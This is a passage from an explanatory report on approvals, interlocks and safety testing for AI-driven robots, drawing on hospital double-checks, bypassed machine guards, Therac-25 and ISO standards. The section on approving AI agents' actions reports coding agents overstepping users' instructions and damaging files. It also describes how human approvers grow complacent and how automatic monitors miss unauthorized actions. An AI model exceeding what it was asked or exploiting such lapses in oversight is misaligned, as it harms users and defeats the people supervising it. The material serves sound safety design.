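With the shared errors, the second check prevents about nine bad actions and refuses about 47,000 good ones, or more than 5,000 for each bad action prevented. That is worthwhile if a bad action could kill someone, but not if the worst result is a dropped parcel. If one proposed action in ten were bad, the ratio would fall to about 48 good actions refused for each bad one prevented. The severity and frequency of bad actions are both reasons to keep dual authorisation for a short list of dangerous actions.

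Reducing shared errors helps more than adding checks. An approver who looks through a window can see things the robot's camera misses, while one who reads a summary from the planning software will repeat most of its mistakes. The 1% figure is also an assumption, and people who approve many requests a day may do much worse.

### Actions that can wait

Approval suits actions that begin at a definite moment, happen fairly rarely and can wait, such as entering a room, lifting a person or switching on a blade. An approver may need five seconds to look and decide, and the robot can stand still until then.

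A robot adjusts its balance and grip too quickly for anyone to approve each movement. A walking policy that sends 50 commands a second would send 250 in five seconds, and a glass that slips out of a robot's hand falls 30 cm in a quarter of a second. A person can instead approve limits in advance, for example on the area, speed, force and duration. A safety channel then enforces these limits, and the learned controller can move the robot freely within them.

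An approval also has to control something the robot needs for the action, or the learned controller could act without approval. For entry to a room, this can be the lock on the door. For a powered blade, it can be the electricity supply, with two switches in series, one for each approval. Lifting a person is harder to control, because the robot uses the same arms to lift a sack. A force limit could block every heavy lift until someone approves it, but it cannot distinguish a child from a box of the same weight. The robot would need learned software to recognise that the load is a person, and if that software failed, the robot could lift the person without approval.

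### Expiry and withdrawal

An approver knows only the situation at the time of approval. If people enter a room at random, once an hour on average, the chance that somebody has come in since the approval is 1.7% after one minute and 15% after ten. A short expiry time limits this risk but requires more frequent approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, warns that people who have to approve too often grow tired and grant broad permissions that the system saves. An automatic check of the room just before the robot enters would allow a longer expiry time without relying on old information.

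An approval can also be used up before it expires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an action that succeeded on an earlier attempt. A robot might give a patient a dose of medicine and lose its connection before reporting it. If the approval is still valid, the robot could give a second dose. AuthGuard-R therefore ties an approval to one action and a counter, and keeps a record of what the robot has already done.

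Withdrawing an approval is easy before the action starts. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a robot partway through can create a new danger. If a robot freezes after lifting a patient halfway out of bed, the patient is left hanging in its arms. The same happens if the approval expires mid-lift, so its time limit should apply to starting the lift, not to finishing it.

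Rules for conventional machines usually call for pausing the work. *Perform Sequencer Direct*, part of a manual for an industrial robot, describes how the robot suspends operation when an external controller withdraws its authority. If someone switches the robot to manual instead, its motors turn off, which would make a humanoid fall. PackML, a standard set of machine states, has more than one way to pause. The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* lists separate "hold" and "suspend" commands, but neither specifies where a robot should put down a patient.

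A pause that looks harmless can be the riskiest part of a robot's work. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes an experiment in which a person and a robot shared a workspace. Overly cautious rules triggered the robot's emergency state, mostly when the person had done nothing dangerous, and the most dangerous situations arose during and after that state. The same rules were strict enough to prevent any injury.

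Gill-Lakhowal recommends that companies define approved exit states for each action, and test them by withdrawing the approval at random moments. For the actions above, the exits could look like this:

| Action | Approval withdrawn before the start | Approval withdrawn partway |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a room | Stay outside | Go back out and clear the doorway |
| Lifting a person | Move the arms away | Lower the person onto the bed or a chair, whichever is closer |
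| Using a powered blade | Leave the blade off | Switch off the blade, hold it still until it stops turning, then pull it back |

The approver should approve the exit together with the action, because the robot has to keep moving after it loses permission for its task. The exit also needs limits on time, speed and area. Without them, a faulty controller could use the approval for the exit to continue the original task.

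The control for withdrawing an approval should be separate from the emergency stop. If the robot is lifting the wrong patient, the operator wants it to lower that patient gently. If its arms are crushing the patient, they must stop squeezing at once without dropping the patient, so neither locking the arms nor cutting their power is enough.

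## Do second approvals and interlocks work in practice?

A second approval protects people only if the approver checks the action, and an interlock, which blocks an action until a stated condition holds, works only if nobody has disabled it. Researchers have hardly studied either on AI-driven robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a moving robot and could redirect it by setting waypoints. Novices stepped in early, while experts waited until the robot ran into obstacles. Waiting makes sense if the robot may get past a box by itself, but an approver has to decide on a cut or a dose of medicine before seeing the result. Most of the useful evidence comes from hospital wards, machine shops and software development.

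### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. This check is a lot like approving a robot's actions, because it is short, nurses repeat it often, and nearly every dose is right.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking found in a search of five databases. Only three were randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. Three studies were of good quality, and one of those showed significantly fewer errors with a double-check. No study showed a difference in harm to patients.

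That is weak support for such a common rule, but it does not show that double-checking fails. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) notes that only seven of the 13 studies tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors, and that five had few participants or few errors. An older study cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, though the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

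*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the double-checks that the rules required, but the second nurse rarely worked out the answer independently, without knowing the first nurse's. In some checks, the first nurse primed the second by giving the answer away, for example by asking "That's 5 ml, isn't it?" The study found that these primed checks were no better than a single nurse at preventing errors or making them less severe.

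Double-checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Even if they prevented as many errors as in the older study, 0.86 per 1,000 doses, preventing each error would take about 124 hours of checking.

Doses that nurses double-checked when no rule required it had fewer and less serious errors. Perhaps the nurses asked for a second opinion when something seemed odd, and both then checked properly. But nurses who are already careful may also ask for more checks, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations. The study also provides little evidence about how well independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

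Two people can perform a check and still miss an error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double-checks missed all 29 errors that could still have been corrected at that point. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons for skipping it.

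The distinction between independent and primed checks probably applies to robots better than any of the error rates do. A supervisor who reads "room empty, path clear" on the robot's console and presses "approve" is doing a primed check. The supervisor sees only the robot's report, while a nurse doing a primed check can also look at the syringe.

### Defeated safeguards

Workers also disable safeguards. They remove the switch on a guard door, bridge its contacts with a wire, or insert a spare key so that the machine runs with the door open. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, surveyed 940 people, mostly safety specialists, about how common this was in metalworking. On average, they estimated that 37% of safeguards were disabled. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken,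 Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this figure into 14% disabled permanently and 23% temporarily.

These are estimates, but the study also examined 202 machines whose safeguards had been defeated. Defeating the safeguard took about 12 minutes on average and required no special tool or key in roughly three-quarters of cases. Most of the machines were less than ten years old.

Workers defeated safeguards mainly to save time. When the researchers asked an open question about reasons, 43% of the answers concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. Others concerned convenience or difficulty seeing the work. But on about 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated safeguards for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard on. Once someone had defeated a safeguard for one task, it usually stayed defeated during normal production.

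On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at 2.5, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the operators' rating was lower because somebody who has reached past an open guard a thousand times without injury concludes that nothing will ever happen.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, collected 839 responses from 2020 to 2022. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently. This suggests some improvement, but the survey covered all industries and asked about machines instead of individual safeguards. For wood and metalworking, the average estimate was almost 30%. Respondents most often said safeguards were defeated while finding and clearing faults (63%).

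Supervisors seem to make a large difference. Where a supervisor had tolerated a bypass at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 23% elsewhere, and accidents from bypassed safeguards were about twice as common. Otto (2022), in an information sheet on the survey, calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to bypass.

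Needless stops add to the temptation because they take up time too. One of the watchdog settings discussed earlier would stop a robot needlessly about 18 times an hour. If each restart took a minute, a bypass that took 12 minutes to set up would save that much time within about 40 minutes, and sooner with a humanoid that sometimes falls when it stops.

The surveys also suggest that safeguards should interfere less with work. According to DGUV, workers defeated light curtains and other safeguards without a physical barrier less often than guard doors, because they usually get in the way less. A technician who can move a robot slowly with an enabling switch also has less reason to bridge the door contact when a part jams. A humanoid cell needs an equivalent for its own faults, such as a mode in which the robot kneels with its arms locked while someone frees a jammed part.

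### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, is the best-known case of a manufacturer replacing hardware interlocks with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients. Only 11 machines were in use, all in the US and Canada.

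The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient got a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

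In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds. The program was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the whole correction. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up with a mixture of the X-ray and electron settings. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault until the hospital explained how fast the operator had typed. The Therac-20's program contained the same error, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

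The operators had also learned to ignore warnings, because malfunctions were routine and nearly all were harmless. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as usual, and the beam hit the patient a second time. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days.

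A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a key at exactly that moment, the beam could fire without the check.

This case applies to robots more directly than the others because the mistake was in the design, not in one profession's habits. A program that decides whether a robot's blade may spin can contain a timing error that testers never trigger. The separate switches described earlier, one for each approval, would limit the damage, as the Therac-20's interlocks did, but they must work independently of the program they guard against. In her 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

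Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as overlooking a situation, so fixing programming errors would not be enough. For example, an interlock that stops a robot's arm whenever someone stands in front of it could work as specified and still let the arm hit a person who is kneeling.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves, now approve huge numbers of actions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that people approve them without checking them.

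Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, and after 50 or more earlier requests only about 5%. An automatic check, itself a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

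| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The automatic check alone stopped 89.0%, so the human approval added about half a percentage point. If human errors had been independent of those of the automatic check, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. Presumably the commands that the check missed also looked harmless to people.

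Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People may check requests more carefully when a robot is about to lift a patient, and a robot may ask for approval only a few times a day. However, one person supervising 50 robots that each ask twice an hour would get a request every 36 seconds and reach 50 in half an hour.

Repetition seems to change the behaviour of professionals on real projects too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Over the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues did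 not directly measure code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to trust the agents more. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which looks more like habit.

Approvers may not notice when their checking becomes less careful. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe lapses in their oversight of AI afterwards, but often did not recognise them at the time. Asking approvers whether they still check carefully is therefore a poor way to find out.

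### Better requests

One remedy for tired approvers is to ask them less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

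The rules cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the actions people hadn't asked for went through, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. Reducing requests helps only if something other than a person's approval determines whether an action goes ahead, which fixed limits on speed or area can do on a robot.

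A single request can also cover several actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of these users probably changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. A robot could ask once to "enter room 12, lift the patient in bed 2, move them to the chair" instead of asking before every movement, provided that the approval covers nothing else.

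The information in an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes showing whether the user could undo the action. For a robot, this would distinguish moving a box from cutting it open.

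The approver also needs information that does not come from the robot's planning software. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic applies this rule to its automatic check. The check receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead to a bad decision. In tests, adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching unauthorised actions. For a human approver, the console could require the approver to enter the number of people in the room before it displays the robot's count, so that the robot's count does not influence the answer. If the numbers differ, the robot stays outside. An approver who has not looked will often enter the wrong number.

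A company can also discourage blind approval by mixing in test requests that the approver should refuse, and following up when someone approves one. Five tests are enough to judge an approver roughly. An approver who catches 80% of bad requests has a 94% chance of catching at least three of the five, while one who catches 5% has a chance of about one in 900. A test request must never be able to move the robot. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen was dangerous. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

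### Why keep a human approver?

Human approval may still be useful, even though people caught only 14% of dangerous commands and an automatic check caught 89%. People did much better in Yan's experiment, where those asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the unrequested ones and an automatic reviewer let through about 46%. They had only 18 requests to review, which is closer to the short list of dangerous actions that a robot should need approval for.

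Automatic checks can misjudge what a user has agreed to, a mistake the user can catch because they know what they meant. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, likewise argues that hospitals should keep independent double-checks but use them judiciously.

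A person on the spot can also see what the robot's cameras miss, but designers may count on this person and relax other safeguards. If a designer raises a robot's speed limit because a human approves each job, and the human catches only one bad request in seven, people near the robot may be worse off than with the lower limit and no approval. The limits and the emergency stop should therefore protect people adequately even if the approver accepts every request.

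## How are stops and interlocks tested before release?

Before anyone works near a robot, its manufacturer needs evidence that the limits, stops and interlocks protect people. The work usually follows the same order. Engineers list the hazards and write a requirement for each safety function. They then check the design on paper, break parts of the system on purpose, and run trials. Finally, someone who did not design the robot reviews the results.

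### Listing the hazards

In the older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every way each part can fail and work out what the machine would then do. For example, a contactor can weld shut, which would leave the motors running, so the circuit needs a second contactor. FMEA works well for broken parts but doesn't cover accidents in which nothing breaks.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part failed. The software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors on the lander's legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Nobody had included the false signal in the software's requirements. Similarly, if a humanoid's raised foot brushes against a box, a sensor in the sole may register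 contact with the floor, and the fallback controller may then freeze the robot on one leg.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Analysts draw a diagram of everything that controls the machine, including people, and ask when each command would be dangerous. A command can be dangerous in four ways, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for turning each into a requirement. The table applies the method to a humanoid that stops, kneels and then switches off.

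| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A person breaks the light curtain and the robot gets no stop command | The safety controller shall send a stop command whenever something breaks the light curtain |
| It causes harm | The safety controller cuts the power while the robot is standing | The safety controller shall not cut power to the legs until the robot is kneeling |
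| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The stop command arrives half a second late | The stop command shall reach the robot within 0.1 seconds |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The stop ends once the person has walked through the beam and into the cell | The safety controller shall maintain the stop until someone resets it |

The second requirement conflicts with the timer described earlier, which cuts the power after two seconds even if the robot is still on its feet. It is much better to find this conflict in a table, before the robot is built.

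Leveson and Thomas, who teach STPA and so are hardly neutral, report that in every comparison it found everything older methods found, and more. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that STPA cannot guarantee that the analysts' model of the system is complete. If the model omits a cleaner who comes in at night, the analysis will not find the hazards to that cleaner. Learned controllers have no engineered components to map STPA's steps onto, so *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for them.

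In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to MammoBot, a prototype with two robot arms that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation. They also went through the procedure step by step, asking what would happen if the robot did not act, acted without a reason, acted too early or too late, or used the wrong force or data. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state.

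MammoBot's arms go soft at the end of a session, a few seconds before staff take over. If staff are not ready, the patient could lose her support even though every part is working. Stefanakos and colleagues turned the hazards they found into requirements that depend less on people acting at the right moment, which is sensible because a patient uses the robot only once every three years.

### Writing the requirement

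Testers need requirements that a robot can either meet or fail. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now requires the specification of each safety function to include the trigger, the reaction, the performance level, the permitted response time, the behaviour when the energy supply fails, the conditions for a restart, and which function has priority if two conflict. Someone must review the specification before design work begins.

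Ding and colleagues wrote a stop requirement for the Siemens cell. If something enters through the open side or someone presses the red button, the robot must reach a "stable balanced standstill" and may not move again until a manual reset. The trigger and restart conditions are clear, but the requirement sets no time limit and does not define "stable", so a robot that took four seconds to stop and then swayed for another ten might still pass.

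A more testable version could read: "When anything breaks the light curtain, the robot shall come to rest on both feet within 1.3 seconds and 0.5 metres, from any walking speed up to 0.5 metres per second and with any load up to 5 kg. It shall not move its feet again until someone resets the stop. If the battery charge falls below 10%, the robot shall put down its load, kneel and switch off its motors."

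### Breaking things on purpose

Validation means checking that the finished safety function meets its specification. The rules for this moved from ISO 13849-2 to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. They require both analysis and tests. DGUV notes that even the simplest design needs at least a functional test, in which someone triggers the stop and checks that it works. For designs meant to survive or detect faults, testers also cause faults deliberately.

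The draft of the next ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) lists the faults that designers must consider. They may rule out some faults under certain conditions, such as a short circuit between two wires if the wires run in separate cables. They may never rule out a broken wire or a contactor that fails to open. They must assume that any function of a programmable chip can fail, including through software errors, and that messages on a data link can arrive corrupted, late, repeated, in the wrong order or not at all.

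Becker's *Validation of machines under consideration of the new EN ISO 13849-2* describes tests for a motor that must stop when someone opens a guard door. The door has two switches connected to two controllers, each of which can stop the motor. To imitate a jammed switch, the tester feeds both controllers a constant "door closed" signal in place of that switch's own, then opens the door. To imitate a welded relay, the tester holds the relay closed and opens the door. In both cases, the motor must still stop, and the controllers must prevent a restart.

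These tests also show which faults stay hidden for a while. If a fault makes one controller withdraw its stop command while the door is open, the other keeps the motor stopped, so the fault may go unnoticed until somebody closes the door or opens it again.

For a humanoid with a separate fallback controller, the corresponding tests could look like this:

| Fault | How the tester causes it | What should happen |
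|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Disconnect one of the red button's two circuits | The robot makes a controlled stop and cannot restart until someone repairs the wire |
| Welded contact | Hold one of the two contactors for the arms closed, then trigger a stop | The other contactor cuts power to the arms, and the robot cannot restart |
| Frozen processor | Halt the computer that runs the walking policy in mid-step | A watchdog runs out, and the fallback controller stops the robot from another computer |
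| Lost radio link | Switch off the transmitter, then separately delay, repeat and reorder messages | The robot stops before the watchdog limit plus the permitted stopping time has passed |
| Flat battery | Lower the supply voltage slowly | The robot puts down its load and kneels while it still has power |
| Sudden loss of power | Disconnect the battery while the robot is walking | The robot falls within an area that people have to keep clear |

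The communication-loss trials in the Siemens cell did not include a frozen processor on the robot. Freezing it would be a much harder test, because the program that receives the stop command runs on the same computer as the walking policy.

In the last test, the robot loses power and falls, so the tester can only measure where it lands and check that the safety distance is large enough. The ISO draft lists switching off the energy as a basic safety principle, but adds that it "is not applicable when loss of energy creates a hazard". A small reserve battery could let the robot lower itself in a controlled way, but the battery would then need its own tests.

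Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip without damaging the chip, and ISO warns that ordinary memory self-tests do not catch this. The draft's worked example uses a rate of 100 errors per billion hours for each megabyte and assumes that half are dangerous. At that rate, a walking policy that occupies 100 megabytes would have five dangerous errors per million hours, five times the limit for PL d. Most flipped bits in a neural network are probably harmless, and error-correcting memory repairs nearly all flipped bits, but a tester can deliberately flip some to check their effect.

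### Stopping a humanoid in every phase of its step

Fault tests show whether the stop command gets through. A robot that receives the command may still fall, depending on what it was doing, so testers have to vary the conditions. The table gives a few sample tests for the requirement above, with illustrative figures.

| Trigger | Speed | Phase of the step | Load | Floor | Passes if the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
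| Light curtain | 0.5 m/s | Both feet down | None | Level | Rests on both feet within 1.3 s and 0.5 m |
| Light curtain | 0.5 m/s | Foot just lifted | 5 kg in front | Level | Does the same and keeps hold of the load |
| Red button | 0.5 m/s | Foot about to land | 5 kg in one hand | 5° downhill | Does the same and keeps hold of the load |
| Red button | Standing | Both feet down, arms over a conveyor | 5 kg in front | Level | Stops its arms within 0.5 s and hits nothing |
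| Lost radio link | 0.5 m/s | Foot just lifted | None | 5° sideways | Rests on both feet within 1.3 s and 0.5 m |
| Low battery | 0.3 m/s | Any | 5 kg in front | Level | Puts down the load, kneels and switches off within 10 s |

In every test, the robot must also stay where it is until someone resets it. A slack line from an overhead rail can protect the robot from damage if it falls. If the line tightens, the test counts as a failure because the line may have held the robot up.

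Four triggers, four phases of the step, three speeds, three loads and three floors give 432 possible combinations to test. Sixteen well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values, such as every trigger with every phase, but they could miss a fall that happens only on a slope, at full speed and with a load in one hand. Testers should therefore add the combinations that the hazard analysis suggests are worst.

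Stopping time also needs a careful definition. Ding and colleagues synchronized logs from the safety controller, the robot and the radio network with high-speed video to measure how long each stage of a stop takes. Ordinary video at 30 frames a second would add an uncertainty of about 33 milliseconds, during which a person walks 5 cm. Timing should end only when the robot has finished its last recovery step, and the distance should be measured to whatever sticks out furthest, which may be the box in its hands.

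Engineers time ten stops on a conventional machine, but that is too few for a humanoid. They need to time 59 of a humanoid's stops to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the slowest 5%.

### Testing interlocks and approvals

Testers check an interlock mostly by trying to make the robot do what it should refuse to do. If an action needs two approvals, the tester withholds one, then the other, then both, and the robot must refuse each time. It must also refuse if an approval has expired, belongs to another action, or is a copy of one the robot has already used. Next, the tester forces closed one of the two switches that block the action. The other switch must still block it, and the robot should report the fault instead of running on a single approval from then on.

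Timing errors are harder to find. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing approval at random moments and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motor or tool. Random timing is a good idea, but it can take many attempts. The Therac-25 error in Yakima could occur on only one in every 256 passes of the program, so testers who pressed the key at random moments would have needed 766 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who read the program looking for this kind of error might have found it sooner, which is one reason to combine tests with analysis.

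### Measuring contact force

Some robots may touch people during normal work, so testers also have to measure how hard these robots push. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot pins a person against something and 280 newtons if the contact is brief and the person can move away. The pressure limits matter because the same force does more harm through a sharp corner than through a flat palm.

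*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, explains the model that connects these limits to the robot's speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. If they meet at speed v, the peak force is

F = v × √(μ × k), where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is its mass, and m_R is the robot's effective mass. The basic method in the final draft of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 sets m_R at half the robot's mass, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. A 20 kg arm therefore has an m_R of 10 kg and a μ of 8 kg, and may hit the chest at up to 0.63 metres per second.

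To check the real robot, testers let it hit a measuring device. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to do this and covers the design of the device and the analysis of the results. A typical device has a spring and a soft cover that imitate a human body part, with one sensor for force and another for pressure. Testers compare the first peak in force with the limit for brief contact, and the force that remains afterwards with the limit for pinning.

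This method suits an arm on a fixed base, because the designer knows its path and can put the device where a hand or shoulder might be. It is much less informative for a falling humanoid. Suppose the 65 kg robot from the earlier example topples and hits someone's chest at 3 metres per second, half the speed at which its head would reach the floor. The same formula gives a force of about 2,000 newtons, seven times the limit. It also gives a chest compression of 8 cm, far more than in the light contacts for which researchers developed the spring model. The formula therefore shows that the fall exceeds the limit, but not how badly it would injure the person.

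The robot may also come to rest on top of the person. It weighs 638 newtons, and just a quarter of that weight on the chest would exceed the limit for pinning, so even a gentle fall could fail the test.

A slow robot can still be unsafe. The draft of ISO 10218-2 treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that acceptable limits depend on the person, and that touching a premature infant's head, for example, requires evidence specific to such infants.

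ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover other hazards related to contact, and ISO gives falling as an example. This may mean a person falling after being pushed, rather than a robot falling. The method does not measure either hazard, though humanoids can cause both.

### What trials can prove

Suppose that a robot stops successfully n times in a row. With 95% confidence, its probability of failing is then no higher than

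p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The twelve successful communication-loss trials in the Siemens cell are compatible with a failure probability of up to 22%. If the probability were any higher, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Stops in a row without failure | Highest failure probability still compatible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

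A single fall raises the number of trials needed to show that a robot falls less than 1% of the time from 299 to 473. Testers therefore have to decide in advance how many trials they will run. If they start again after every fall until they get 299 successes in a row, even a robot that falls 1% of the time will eventually pass. Starting again is fair only if they have found and fixed the cause of the fall.

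The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's real work. If testers spread 300 stops evenly over 60 combinations of speed, load and floor, each combination gets five stops. A robot that fails 45% of the time in one combination would still have a 5% chance of passing all five stops there.

Safety functions have limits on dangerous failures per hour, which are harder to verify. The limit for PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing that a function fails less often than that takes about 3 million hours without such a failure. One robot running continuously would need 342 years. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would need nine months, but by then they would already be working near people. Digit's 65,000 hours behind barriers are about 2% of the 3 million. A broken stop function also goes unnoticed until someone needs or tests it, so hours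 in which neither happens are little evidence that it works.

Testing the balancing part of the stop is quicker if testers count stops rather than hours. If people trigger a stop once in 100 hours, a failure rate of one in 10,000 stops means one failed stop per million hours. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than this takes about 30,000 successful stops. At two minutes each, ten robots could complete them in just over four days of continuous testing. But a robot that shares an aisle with people might stop ten times an hour, and it would then need 30 million successful stops. Proving the stop by trials alone therefore becomes less feasible as a humanoid relies on it more often.

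### Why certification combines several kinds of evidence

In Becker's example with the guard door, the calculated rate is 5.4 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which meets PL d. Confirming this by running a complete machine would take about 5.5 million hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate the rate from figures for each part, which manufacturers can base on large numbers of identical parts. Engineers also analyze the circuit to show that no single fault disables the stop, and they run a few dozen fault tests to confirm that the real circuit behaves as they assumed in the analysis.

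Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the others. A functional test finds within a minute that a wire is connected to the wrong terminal, a fault the calculation cannot detect, but the test cannot show that a part will last 20 years.

This scheme suits the light curtain, emergency stop button and safety controller of a humanoid cell, but not the robot's balancing, because no manufacturer publishes a failure rate for staying upright and nobody can check a walking policy line by line. Most of the evidence for balancing therefore has to come from trials, which can realistically show failure probabilities as low as perhaps one in a thousand or one in ten thousand for the conditions tested.

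### What outside inspectors check

According to TÜV Rheinland, someone other than the designer should carry out the validation. This person can work for the same company, but manufacturers often also hire an outside body, partly because customers ask for it.

An inspector spends much of the time reviewing documents. According to Becker, the validation plan includes the safety functions under test, the standards, the fault lists, the methods and the people responsible. The inspector checks whether the results match the plan and whether the designer's claims are justified. A claim of 99% diagnostic coverage should come with an explanation and a fault test. If the designer has claimed 15 points for separate cable routes, the cables in the machine should run separately.

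Inspectors do not normally recheck the internals of certified parts. Under the ISO draft, engineers need not repeat the internal checks on a validated safety controller, but they must check how it is configured and connected. This saves a great deal of work, though the inspection then relies on the certificates being correct.

Before final certification, the inspection lab that NVIDIA runs for Agility and other robot makers checks whether the manufacturer has correctly integrated NVIDIA's safety hardware and software. The certification body can then concentrate on the manufacturer's own software, which for a humanoid includes the hardest part, keeping the robot upright when it stops. A certificate for the computer and its person detector would not show that the robot can do this.

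A certificate for "Emergency stop, PL d" may cover only the route from the button to the robot's computer, so customers should ask which function a certificate covers and where that function ends.

### After repairs and software updates

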